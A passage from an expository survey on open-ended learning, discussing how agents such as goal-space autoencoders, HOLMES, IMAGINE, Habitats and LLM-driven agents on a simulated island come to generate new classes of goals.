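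Péré and colleagues measured how evenly each agent's results covered the positions the arm could reach. Some agents with learned goal spaces matched an agent that received the ball's true coordinates. Using ten numbers in the learned code, when the ball's position requires only two, did not make exploration worse. One type of autoencoder led to less efficient exploration, so the engineer's choice of learning algorithm still mattered.

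The learned space also contained goals the arm could not achieve. The ball appeared anywhere in a square, but the arm could reach only the circle that fits inside it, so about 21% of the positions (1 − π/4) were out of reach. These goals still have some use, because an agent that aims beyond its past results has to vary its attempts at the edge of what it can already do.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, gave the autoencoder more jobs. Their method, RIG, uses a *variational* autoencoder, whose training also pulls the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution. A random draw from that distribution usually decodes to a plausible image, so the agent can "imagine" a goal by drawing a code. The policy receives codes in place of images, and the reward comes from codes too:

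r = −‖*e*(*s*) − *e*(*g*)‖

Here *e* is the encoder, *s* is the current image and *g* is the goal image. The reward is highest when the two codes coincide. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would work badly because two very similar arrangements of objects can differ in many pixels. The agent also relabels about half of its practice data with newly imagined goals, a variation on the hindsight trick that made learning efficient enough for a real robot.

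Péré and colleagues froze the encoder before practice began, partly because this made the system easier to analyse. They also compared this to the first weeks of life, when infants watch a great deal but can do very little. RIG keeps training its encoder as the robot gets into situations missing from the first images, so its goal language changes during practice. A code such as (0.3, −1.2) may stand for one arrangement of objects early on and a slightly different one later.

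In both designs, the engineer chooses the camera, the length of the code, the training procedure, and the rule that close codes count as success. Both agents judge success from single images, so neither can aim for the ball to have visited a corner earlier.

Whether this is generator extension is debatable. The learned space is poorer than a language that could describe every set of images, because two images with the same code can never be different goals. But the untrained agent doesn't have that language. It has a camera and a network with random weights, and it can't sample, score or pursue a goal about the ball's position. After training it can, although nobody wrote a template for ball positions. In a second environment, Péré and colleagues replaced the ball with an arrow, and the same procedure had to find a code for the arrow's orientation as well as its position.

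Later work on RIG has dealt largely with goals the robot cannot reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) criticises RIG for assuming that the robot can reach every state in its training images at any time. If the table holds a red block, for example, the robot cannot reach a goal image that shows a blue one. The 2019 method therefore takes the current scene into account when it generates goals. According to *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025), this is only a partial remedy because the method has no explicit physical reasoning. The 2025 method builds physics into the autoencoder. This may well make the goals more sensible, but it does so by having the designer supply more of the goal space.

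### A growing collection of goal spaces

An agent with a single code space can get stuck with one way of judging how outcomes differ. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer studied this problem in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020). They used Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which simple local rules make patterns grow on a grid. Some patterns are compact and move about like animals, while others spread across the grid as stripes or spirals. The agent chooses a starting pattern and the settings of the rules, lets the grid run for 200 steps, and encodes the final image. Like the robot arm, it explores by picking goals in the code space.

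The first experiments tested five fixed goal spaces, three designed by hand and two learned in advance. Each agent's discoveries varied widely when measured in its own goal space but little when measured in the others. One space was meant to describe texture in general, but the agent using it found only vertical stripes, with many different spacings. Training a single autoencoder throughout the search did not solve the problem either. Its features stopped changing after two rounds of training, when the agent had found only 200 patterns.

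Their alternative, HOLMES, starts with one small autoencoder and grows a tree of them:

1. The autoencoder trains on the patterns found so far until its reconstruction error levels off. There must also be a minimum number of patterns and training steps.
2. HOLMES freezes this autoencoder and divides its patterns into two clusters according to their codes. The boundary between the clusters never moves again.
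3. HOLMES creates a new autoencoder for each cluster, with connections that let it reuse the parent's features.
4. Each new pattern passes down the tree to the autoencoder for its cluster, which goes on training and may split in its turn.

The agent sets a goal by picking one of the autoencoders at the ends of the branches and then a point in that autoencoder's code space.

The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, with 5,000 runs each time, the first 1,000 of them random. They stopped the tree after 11 splits. It started with one autoencoder and each split added two, so it ended with 23. Together, these had less capacity than the single autoencoder used for comparison, and they learned very different features from one another. The agent with the single autoencoder found many kinds of compact pattern but few kinds of spreading pattern, whereas the agent with HOLMES found more variety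 than random search in both categories. A simulated user could also steer the search by scoring the branches after each split, which took about six clicks each time. This increased the variety in whichever category the user preferred.

Splitting can extend the range of goals the agent can express. If the parent autoencoder gives two spirals the same code, both satisfy exactly the same goals in its space. A child autoencoder that trains mostly on spirals may learn to distinguish them, and the agent can then aim for one in particular.

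An agent can discover a new kind of thing without gaining a new kind of goal. The researchers also continued the search for another 10,000 runs without further splits, and it found creatures that emit other patterns, whose existence the original work on Lenia had left as an open question. The agent could not have been aiming for emission, because emission happens over time and the agent encodes only the final image, so it had no descriptor for emission.

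Much of HOLMES stays fixed, including the splitting rule, the two-way branching and the frozen boundaries, and Etcheverry and colleagues themselves call the architecture rigid. A later account of HOLMES, *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness ?* (2023), acknowledges that the engineer's choice of training method and clustering algorithm affects which patterns are grouped together, and that this greatly influences where the agent searches.

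Partly inspired by this line of work, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, distinguish two orders of open-ended problem. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. In a *first-order* problem, all the goals come from one goal space. In a *second-order* problem, one open-ended process generates goal spaces and another generates goals within each of them. A nursemaid that receives new babies forever has a first-order problem at most. HOLMES generates goal spaces, but only until it reaches its limit of 11 splits.

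Sigaud and colleagues point out that first-order problems can be trivial, since an agent that must count to ever larger numbers never runs out of new goals. They add that second-order problems can be trivial too. For example, a program could output the goal space "babies within one metre of the charger", then "within two metres", and so on without end.

The distinction also depends on how we divide up the goals. If we label each goal with the number of its original space and put all the labelled goals into one large space, the second-order problem becomes a first-order one. So a second-order problem doesn't guarantee new primitives. This doesn't undermine Sigaud and colleagues' definition, because they accept that novelty is relative to an observer. They leave it to future work to explain how an agent discovers new goal spaces.

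### Naming a combination and inventing a predicate

Codes are hard to combine, but an agent whose goal language consists of predicates and rules can use one new predicate in an unlimited number of goals. The source of new predicates therefore matters a great deal.

In *library learning*, a system that solves problems by writing programs finds fragments that recur in its solutions and adds them to a library of named functions. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, alternates between solving problems and compressing its solutions in this way. Suppose a check for symmetry takes 20 symbols and occurs in 12 of an agent's programs, for a total of 240 symbols. If the agent writes the check once and refers to it by a one-symbol name, it needs about 32. These names are abbreviations, so they make goals easier to find without extending the range of goals the agent can express.

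*Predicate invention* comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which a system learns logical rules from examples and background facts. The system introduces a predicate that appears in neither. Often this is only another abbreviation, but not always. Suppose the nursemaid's language has "next to", "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", and it would be useful to keep ill babies out of any huddle that contains healthy ones. Two babies are in the same huddle if a chain of neighbours connects them. The nursemaid can describe a chain of two babies, or three, or any other fixed length, but it is a standard result in logic that no single formula in this language covers chains of every length. Two rules with an invented predicate do:

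- *A* and *B* are in the same huddle if *A* is next to *B*.
- *A* and *B* are in the same huddle if *A* is next to some baby that is in the same huddle as *B*.

The predicate's definition uses the predicate itself, so the nursemaid cannot replace it with older vocabulary. Adding the predicate extends the original goal language, but only because the learning system already permitted self-referential definitions. If the goal language had permitted them too, it could already have expressed huddles.

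An agent's ontology is its stock of concepts for kinds of things, properties and relations. Sloman calls an extension of an ontology "non-definitional" if it adds concepts that cannot be defined in terms of the old ones. This raises the question of how such concepts can mean anything to the agent. Sloman answers that the theory that uses a concept fixes much of its meaning, and that links from the theory to observation narrow the meaning further without defining the concept.

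Suppose the nursemaid predicts each baby's health from its position, charge, age and injuries, and some babies keep doing worse than predicted. It could posit a hidden condition, loneliness, that builds up while a baby gets little attention, fades in good company, and makes the baby do badly. The nursemaid would then have a small theory of what causes loneliness, what relieves it and what it does, along with some relevant evidence, but no test that settles whether a particular baby is lonely.

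The nursemaid still has to judge loneliness from its observations, but it now has a goal, "baby 4 is not lonely", that it can wrongly believe it has achieved. It could not make that mistake if the goal merely named a pattern in the observations. The designer supplies the ability to posit hidden conditions and the form such conditions can take. If the learning rule allows only yes-or-no conditions, for instance, the nursemaid cannot posit degrees of loneliness.

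### Generators that produce generators

A system may invent a predicate just to improve its predictions. The predicate gives the agent a goal only if a generator uses it.

In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) argues that a motive need not come from an expected reward. Evolution or a designer can build in a mechanism that produces a motive under certain conditions, rather like a reflex. The agent may act on the motive without knowing what good it does, and the benefit, such as information picked up during play, may arrive much later. The nanny's distance check, for example, produces a rescue goal without anyone in the nursery anticipating a reward. Sloman also allows for mechanisms that produce new motive generators, and for mechanisms that produce those mechanisms.

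In the nursery, the distance check is an ordinary generator. A mechanism one level up might search a record of events for kinds that tend to come before injuries and install a check for each, which would give the agent generators that nobody wrote. After several collisions near the charger, the mechanism would install a generator for the goal of clearing the area round the charger. A second mechanism, above the first, might change what the first mechanism looks for, so that it also installed checks for events that come before flat batteries.

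Adding levels doesn't by itself extend the goal language. If the nursemaid can recognise 30 kinds of event, a mechanism that installs one check for each kind can produce at most 30 generators. A higher level only affects which of the 30 it installs, so it changes the reachable range but not the expressible range. The expressible range grows once the mechanism can also use invented predicates. A nursemaid that has invented a predicate for loneliness could install a thirty-first check, and would then have both the descriptor and a generator that turns it into a goal.

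Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, start from the opposite view, that goals are abstractions of reward. They argue for it partly by ruling out other sources of goals. If a teacher supplied the goals, the agent would not be developing them autonomously, and the statistics of what an agent perceives cannot determine what is worth wanting. They consider reward the most basic signal that can. If they are right about statistics, an autoencoder alone can never produce a goal. Péré and colleagues' agent supports this. Its autoencoder supplies a space of possible goals, but the agent pursues them because it is built to practise, and it does not prefer any particular position for the ball.

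Rolf and Asada write the reward for taking action *a* in context *c* as:

r(*c*, *a*) = −‖*h*(*c*) − *f*(*a*)‖² + *e*₁(*c*) + *e*₂(*a*)

The function *h* maps the context to a goal, and *f* maps the action to its effect, expressed in the same terms. The first part of the reward is highest when the effect matches the goal, and the last two parts account for whatever depends on the context alone or the action alone. Rolf and Asada show that, given suitable features, this form can approximate any continuous reward function as closely as desired, and in infinitely many ways. The existence of such a formula is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a goal. There is better evidence if the agent uses *h* and *f* to control its actions.

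In the main experiment, a simulated arm with three joints received more reward the more visually striking material it had in its field of view. A view of the hand and the object close together was more striking than a view of either alone. The agent's context consisted of the object's position, the hand's previous position, and two irrelevant random numbers. After training on up to a million movements in each of five trials, the agent's *h* tracked the object's position and its *f* tracked the hand's position. The movements it chose using them brought the hand into contact with the object every time.

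Reaching was a new goal class relative to what was built into the agent, because nobody had supplied a template for it. But the designers did supply the reward and the image processing that located the hand and the object, and they decided that goals should consist of two numbers. Rolf and Asada leave open whether the resulting goals are the robot's "own". The arm's controller learned to reach from the relation between actions and their estimated effects, without using the reward directly. However, the goal had formed because of the reward, and a different reward would probably have produced a different goal.

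### Building a new purpose when the old one is exhausted

HOLMES creates a new goal space when the old one stops improving. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar trigger for creating new purposes. In its mathematical model, a purpose determines which signals count as data. For example, a nursemaid that cares only about ditches would treat the babies' positions as data and their cries as noise.

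Learning under one purpose eventually levels off, because more data of the same kind adds less and less. Once performance is within a fixed margin of its ceiling, purpose-transformation rules generate candidates for the next purpose from the current one and its predecessors. A candidate qualifies only if it gives meaning to a signal that had none under any earlier purpose. The agent adopts a qualifying candidate and starts learning again.

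The answer depends almost entirely on the transformation rules, which Hegelich and colleagues leave "largely unspecified" when they introduce them. They do show that some obvious rules fail. Joining two purposes with "and" only narrows what counts as data. Adding "or" and "not" lets the agent form new purposes, but only a limited number. For an agent that starts with three primitive purposes, each signal is either relevant or irrelevant to each purpose, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of signal. Every new purpose has to bring in at least one new kind, so the first purpose can have at most seven successors. The agent then can't go any further, so the limit has been "displaced upward by one level rather than removed".

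Their solution relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic contains sentences it can neither prove nor refute. An agent that fails to prove such a sentence can record the steps where the attempt stalled and add an axiom that settles one of them either way. The enlarged system also has undecidable sentences, so the agent can repeat this process indefinitely.

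This gives an endless supply of new axioms, but it is less clear that it gives new classes of goals. The agent can already write down a sentence that it cannot decide, so settling that sentence changes what the agent accepts but not what it can express. To express more, the enlarged system needs new vocabulary. Hegelich and colleagues allow for this and say it would let the agent formulate purposes it could not express before. However, the vocabulary has to come from transformation rules that are there from the start, as is the instruction to build a new purpose whenever the old ones level off.

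### Does a fixed learning rule only move the limit?

The same objection applies to all these mechanisms. Let *U* be an agent's learning rule, and let *x* be everything its sensors deliver in its lifetime. The goal language the agent ends up with is *U*(*x*). Since *U* is fixed, so is the set of languages it could produce from all possible inputs. On this view, an agent that appears to extend its goal language is only picking a language from a fixed set, much as the nursemaid picks goals from a fixed set of templates. If the agent can revise its learning rule, some fixed rule governs the revisions, and the objection applies to that rule instead.

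The set may be enormous, but it is finite, and the designer fixed it by choosing the network. An encoder with a million 32-bit weights, for example, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, each of which is a way of coding images.

A fixed rule can still give an agent a language that grows. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. A rule that endlessly adds a truth predicate for the previous language therefore adds a new primitive each time. The rule determines the whole series in advance, but the agent never has the whole series, and at each stage it can express something it could not express before.

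Hegelich and colleagues prove a limit on closed agents, which receive nothing from outside. Suppose each extension must add at least one bit of information that no short program could derive from the earlier history. After a million extensions, the history contains about a million bits. But a closed agent's history is determined by its initial program and the number of steps it has taken, and their proof's encoding of a number up to a million takes only about 40 bits. A closed agent with a short program therefore could not have produced that history, and one with a longer program would also fail once the required history was long enough.

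An agent can gain information in this sense without gaining a new class of goals. A coin toss adds a bit that nobody could have derived, though that bit may only decide which baby the nursemaid charges first. The series of truth predicates adds a new primitive at every step but almost no information, because a short rule generates the series. The theorem therefore supports part of the objection, that a closed agent cannot be an unlimited source of information, but it does not show that a closed agent's goal language must stop growing.

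In any case, the agents that researchers build are not closed, because new data keep arriving through their sensors. Hegelich and colleagues list external information as one way around their theorem, and engineers can give the same reply to the regress, even though the learning rule is fixed. If two copies of Péré and colleagues' agent start with the same untrained network, and one is shown a ball and the other an arrow, they will end up with different goal languages. Nobody could tell from the shared learning rule which agent had learned which language.

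This is a good reply to the claim that the designer has already supplied every goal the agent will ever have. It doesn't refute the claim that the set of possible languages is fixed, and the two sides may partly be disagreeing about what "limit" means. The reply is stronger for some agents than for others. Suppose a designer installs two finished goal languages in a robot, and a single sensor reading selects one. The data contribute one bit, and the designer contributes everything else. An autoencoder learns far more from its data, although the network and the training procedure still make some features much easier to learn than others. Both designs rest on a fixed rule, but they differ in how much of the final goal language came from the data.

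An agent cannot learn from new data what its sensors cannot detect, but it can receive other agents' concepts through those sensors as well as pictures. For this reason, Hegelich and colleagues turn to groups of agents with a shared, growing memory, though they accept that a closed group of fixed agents is itself a fixed agent. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent *teachable* if others can influence how it generates goals, and they expect a teachable agent to find new goal spaces much more easily than one that works alone. A nursemaid might need years of data to posit loneliness, but if somebody tells it that baby 4 is lonely and baby 6 isn't, it at least knows there is a difference to look for.

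## Generating goals in language and code

An agent that understands a goal described in words can pursue it. If the agent can also break the description into parts, it can recombine them into goals nobody has mentioned to it. Code allows the same thing, because a small set of elements can be combined in an enormous number of ways. Since about 2020, researchers have used language and code to build agents whose goals range much more widely than coordinates or images allow.

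### Recombining sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) presents an early system of this kind, IMAGINE. Its agent acts in a small simulated world, and a simulated partner comments on the results. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent picks a sentence that it has heard or imagined and encodes it as a list of numbers. Before it has heard any sentences, it uses random numbers.
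2. It acts for one episode with that code as its goal.
3. The partner gives sentences that are true of the final state. The agent adds them to its known goals and uses them to train a reward function, which judges whether a sentence is true of a state.
4. The agent recombines parts of known sentences into new ones. For example, if it has heard "grasp the cat", "grasp the plant" and "grow the cat", it can imagine "grow the plant".
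5. It relabels past attempts with both heard and imagined goals, using the reward function as judge, and updates its policy.

Agents that imagined goals did better on sentences withheld from training than agents that practised only the goals they had heard. Growing plants was hard because the agents had heard about growing animals, which in this world grow with either food or water, whereas plants grow only with water. At first, the agents brought plants food or water. The reward function, trained on animal growth, could also detect growth in plants, so practising the imagined goal shifted the agents towards bringing water.

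Suppose the partner uses three verbs, three colours and ten nouns, which make 90 three-word goals. An agent that has heard 30 of them can imagine the other 60 by recombining their words. If the partner then starts to use a fourth colour word, 30 more goals become possible. The new word can add a primitive because the reward function learns from examples what the word applies to. Recombination only reaches goals that the existing words can already express, so in IMAGINE any extension of the goal language comes from the partner.

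*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) gave this role to a language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text from a huge collection of human writing. In a text-based world, the model describes what the agent has achieved, suggests harder goals built from subgoals the agent has mastered, and supplies a reward function for each one. Nobody hand-coded the goals, and the agent's vocabulary now depends on the language model rather than on one partner's remarks.

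### Games that people invented

People also make new goals out of familiar parts. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers contacted 192 people, of whom 114 finished. They kept 98 games after excluding those that were unclear, duplicated or against the rules.

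The researchers translated each game by hand into a domain-specific language, a programming language made for one purpose. Every game has "preferences", which describe what the player should do, and a scoring rule, and it may also have a set-up and an ending. The language includes predicates such as being in, on or near something, and expressions for the order of events. In this language, throwing a ball into a bin is roughly a moment when the player holds the ball, then a stretch when the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it, then a moment when it lies still in the bin. An interpreter can run a game's program on a recording of someone playing and return a score.

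Davidson and colleagues started from a standard language for planning problems and changed it whenever participants described something it couldn't express well. They left out two games as too complex, including one that referred to the experiment's controls. The researchers extended the generator themselves, which is partly why the finished language fits the games well.

The games reuse a few structures heavily. They contain 126 different structures, such as "the player holds something", ignoring which objects are involved. The five most common account for nearly half of all uses, while 63 appear only once. The participants also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

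A random combination of these parts would usually make a poor game, so the researchers built a generator with two components. The first is a fitness function, which scores a game by a weighted sum of 89 features, such as whether its parts refer to one another and whether anyone has been observed doing what it requires. To set the weights, they made 1,024 corrupted versions of each human game by replacing a random piece of its program with a randomly generated one. They adjusted the weights so the real games scored higher than the corrupted ones.

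The second component searches for games that are fit and varied. It keeps an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different combination of characteristics, such as how many kinds of throwing and stacking a game involves. At each step, it takes a game from the archive and alters it or crosses it with another. The result enters the archive if its cell is empty or holds a less fit game. The search starts from random programs and doesn't use the human games directly, though the fitness function was trained on them.

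The 98 human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells, so the researchers could compare generated games from the same cells as human ones with games from cells that no participant had reached. They recruited 100 people to rate nine games each, three of each type, without telling them which was which. This produced 892 evaluations on seven five-point scales. The table gives some of the estimated differences, measured on the underlying scale of the statistical model and not in rating points:

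| Rating | Human games minus generated games in the same cells | Human games minus generated games in other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

None of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant, but all those in the last column are, except for creativity. Raters therefore could not reliably tell human games from generated ones in familiar territory, but they found the games from unfamiliar territory less human-like, less fun and harder to understand.

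The generated games in familiar cells were not just copies of human games. Davidson and colleagues checked which recorded episodes of play would count towards each game, and only 7 of the 30 pairs of human and generated games shared more than half of the relevant episodes. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the games are equally good, since raters agreed rather little and the estimates are consistent with a modest gap. For unfamiliar cells, the reported gap may even understate the true difference, because the researchers dropped the ten least fit of those games from the analysis, and less fit games tended to get lower ratings for fun and human-likeness.

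One game from an unfamiliar cell awards 40 points for each dodgeball in a bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the same bin. Each part makes sense, but the whole has no obvious point. The language can express an unlimited number of games, but the generator scores how worthwhile they are based on 98 examples, and its scores are less reliable for games unlike those examples. It also favours typical games, and the games it scored as fitter were rated more fun but less creative.

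The researchers doubt that every goal fits this format. They give the example "I want to do well in school", which has no obvious translation into a program. Their generator also only writes goal descriptors, and no agent tries to achieve them.

### Habitats

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a Google DeepMind system that trains an agent on every goal it generates. Each goal is a reward program written in Python, a function of the form

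R(s, a, s′, info) → a number

where *s* is the state before the action, *a* is the action, *s′* is the state afterwards, and "info" holds extra details such as a robot's speed. The program may keep its own memory during an episode, so it can reward goals that depend on history, like "baby 1 has visited the infirmary".

Habitats maintains a population of pairs, each made up of a reward program and a policy trained on it. One generation has five steps:

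1. Habitats trains a new policy from scratch for each new reward program. Older policies stay as they are.
2. It tests every policy under every reward program. With *N* pairs, this gives an *N* × *N* table of scores, called the cross-fitness matrix.
3. A pair survives only if its policy does at least as well on its own reward program as every other policy in the population, and better than random actions.
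4. A language model called the Planner reads the matrix and a summary of the population's quality and diversity. It decides how many new programs to create, chooses up to three parents for each, and writes an instruction in English.
5. A second language-model role, the Mutator, turns each instruction into code. If a program fails a syntax check or a test run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts.

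The survivors and the new programs then form the next generation.

Suppose an agent arranges cards in three places on a table. One program rewards ascending order, another rewards ascending order with equal steps, and a third rewards three cards of the same value. The cross-fitness matrix might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Policy trained on | Score for ascending order | Score for equal steps | Score for a triplet |
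|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Equal steps | 90 | 85 | 0 |
| Triplet | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The policy trained on equal steps also sorts the cards better than the policy trained on ascending order, so Habitats drops the ascending-order program. The population can still sort cards, but sorting is no longer a separate goal.

The researchers measure diversity by the angle between the rows, after rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1. In this example, the first two policies are about 0.08 apart and each is 1 away from the triplet policy, so the average distance is 0.69. Two programs with very different code therefore add little diversity if they teach nearly the same behaviour.

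Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats three times in each of four simulated environments: a card game with no built-in objective and three standard control problems, which involved a cart with a pole attached, a one-legged hopper, and a two-legged runner called Cheetah. They compared it with two simpler methods, "Direct Mutation", which generates variations on the survivors without a Planner, and "Independent Generation", which writes each program without using a parent. Averaged over the four environments, Habitats ended with a diversity of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for Direct Mutation (a ratio of about 1.8) and 0.16 for Independent Generation (about 2.5).

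These ratios need some caution because there were only three runs per environment, and they varied a lot. Each method's diversity is also measured with the reward programs it generated, so the methods are not scored by the same measure. The comparison of agents that explored Lenia had the same problem.

A fairer comparison used ten card tasks that the researchers had fixed before evolution began. For each method, they froze 15 surviving policies and trained a controller to choose which one to follow at each step. They compared each controller with a policy trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the Habitats controller had a win rate of 62% against that policy, counting ties as half. The rates were 53% for Direct Mutation and 47% for Independent Generation. After 5,000 episodes, however, Direct Mutation was slightly ahead of Habitats, at 48% to 47%. None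 of these figures includes the computation used to evolve the policies.

Evolution had no access to the ten tasks, but many of them resemble goals that Habitats had generated. Sorting cards in ascending order resembles *The Sorting Table*, collecting triplets resembles *The Perfect Triplet*, reaching a target sum resembles *The Magic Fifteen*, and making a "sandwich" of two equal cards around another resembles *The Symmetric Sandwich*. A language model had apparently generated much the same card games as a group of researchers had devised, which helps to explain why the evolved skills were useful.

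### What still limits the goals

Python is a general-purpose language, so one limit on Habitats is the information a reward program receives rather than the language it is written in. In the card game, the program receives the card in the agent's hand, the three cards on the table, the rest of the deck, and a few details such as the step count. The hand and the three table positions can each be empty or hold a card from 1 to 8, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 observations. Any set of these observations is a possible goal, so there are 2^6,561 possible goals, a number with 1,976 digits, without counting goals that require memory.

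Many of the evolved goals narrow an earlier one. *The Sorting Table* accepts 56 arrangements of three cards in ascending order. *The Stepping Stones* also requires equal steps, which leaves 12, and *The Consecutive Run* requires steps of one, which leaves 6. Other goals involve prime numbers, which sorting doesn't need. These add nothing to the vocabulary, though they may appear to. With eight card values, there are only 2⁸ = 256 properties that depend on a card's value, and a program could always have defined the primes by listing {2, 3, 5, 7}. The language model's contribution was to pick that set over one like {1, 4, 6, 7}, which has no name and no apparent interest.

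An agent can have a well-formed goal descriptor but lack the observations it needs to pursue the goal. In Cheetah, for example, reward programs have access to the underlying physics simulation, so one could reward the robot for returning to its starting line. But the policy's observations leave out horizontal position, so it has no direct way to tell where the line is.

The language model's prior, meaning its tendency to write some programs more readily than others, has a large effect on which goals come up. In the card game, the researchers replaced only the language model. The final diversity with Gemini 4 Argon was 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the cards and the programming language were unchanged, the expressible range stayed the same and only the reachable range differed.

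The prompts also influence this. Bolouri and colleagues present a smooth backward gallop as their clearest example of a discovered behaviour, but their description of Cheetah, which goes to both the Planner and the Mutator, lists "running backward" among its examples of interesting objectives. A better example is *The Downward Stroller*, in which the cart moves steadily with its pole hanging straight down. The usual aim is to balance the pole upright, and none of the listed examples suggests keeping it down.

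Habitats is also limited by the combination of a survival rule that never changes and a fixed amount of training for each new policy. In the main experiments, a robot policy had 100,000 steps, or 100 full-length episodes. A somersault might be an excellent goal, but if the policy does no better than random actions by then, Habitats discards the goal along with those that make no sense. When the researchers tested longer evolution, they also gave each Cheetah policy 50 million steps, which presumably made harder goals viable without any change to the goal language.

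In the card game, diversity levelled off near 0.6 when the researchers extended evolution from 15 generations to 30. They say their bounded environments and interfaces "preclude claims of unbounded open-ended evolution".

### Who acquires the goals?

Each policy in Habitats trains on a single reward program and then stays frozen, so only the population acquires new goals. Habitats therefore doesn't quite address whether an individual agent can acquire new classes of goals.

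*Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which one agent accumulates the goals. A language model writes the goals as code for reward functions, guided by estimates of how difficult and learnable they are. A single goal-conditioned learner then practises the goals on which it is making progress. In preliminary experiments, this method produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than an adaptation of an earlier system.

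A single learner can carry skills from one goal to the next, so a hard goal may become learnable once the agent has mastered easier ones. In Habitats, every new policy starts from scratch, so hard goals are less likely to survive, but a bizarre goal can have its own specialist policy without disturbing the others. The single learner is closer to an agent that acquires goals over a lifetime, but its goals come from a language model, and it adopts them because a fixed procedure makes it practise whatever it is improving at.

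### Letting language models choose

A language model can also act as the agent and choose its own goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that could write and run code, read and write files, and keep notes between runs. On each run, the model had to set itself a task and solve it.

When left alone for several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs to recognise square and perfect numbers. These are typical programming exercises, and the researchers conclude that the tasks follow the statistical patterns of the training data. If the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same task again. It explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged it to,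 and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. The study is qualitative and the model was small even for its time, so it is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave much stronger models more time and a world to act in. Their agent, Eko, controls a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It perceives the island as text and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Thirteen copies, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there. Every hour the island and the conversation reset, but the agent's notes remained. The researchers set no task. They started each session with the word "Begin" and, whenever the agent stopped, automatically prompted it to carry on with whatever it wanted to do.

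The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures in cubes and ran experiments on the island's physics. One propped up the ring as a basketball hoop and, an hour later, set up cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Another made up a course that required hopping round a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground. A third recorded 50 juggling catches in a row, then worked out that the cube had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again with a stricter rule. Nobody had defined a catch, so in this case the agent revised its own goal descriptor.

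An agent's beliefs affected which goals it set. Agent 12 wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing and that climbing was a "dead end". This was false, and the agent never got onto a platform. It spent most of its time arranging cubes into figures on the ground, a new one each session, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It could still describe the goal of standing on the highest peak, but its mistaken belief kept it from reaching that goal.

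The agents also learned new methods by exploring. Several discovered that they could throw an object much higher in mid-jump. The designers had not known about this effect because the coding model that wrote the simulator had added it without being asked. When the researchers later set specific tasks, agents with 30 hours' experience got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest peak, compared with 3.5 for new agents. A better way to throw may make more goals achievable, but it is not a new class of goal.

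The agents' instructions described Eko as naturally curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this description and found no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the underlying model had a much larger effect. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, all with the curious persona, did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The variety therefore seems to come largely from the model, and so perhaps from values acquired in training. However, the list of activities was drawn up from watching the runs, so it may miss things that didn't fit its categories.

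### New relative to what?

Many of these goals are new relative to the designers' templates. The creators of the island did not program bowling, and nobody at Google DeepMind wrote a template for prime cards arranged in a peak. These systems go well beyond the nursemaid in this respect. The backward gallop is a weaker example of a new goal, because the designers had already named it.

Python can express any computable goal, so none of the goals is new relative to the programming language. The language is therefore a poor standard for distinguishing Habitats from a system that only varies a robot's target speed.

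The training data provide a more informative standard, but one that is harder to apply. A language model's training data include text about primes, sandwiches, bowling and sailboats. They may not include a row of three prime cards with the highest in the middle, but they include all the parts of that goal. The goal therefore belongs to a new class if we sort goals by template, but not if we sort them by primitives. The same applies to the names the Eko agents coined, such as "Grand Slam" for placing a cube on each of the island's eleven raised platforms in one session. Like the named functions in a program library, these names abbreviate something the agent could already describe.

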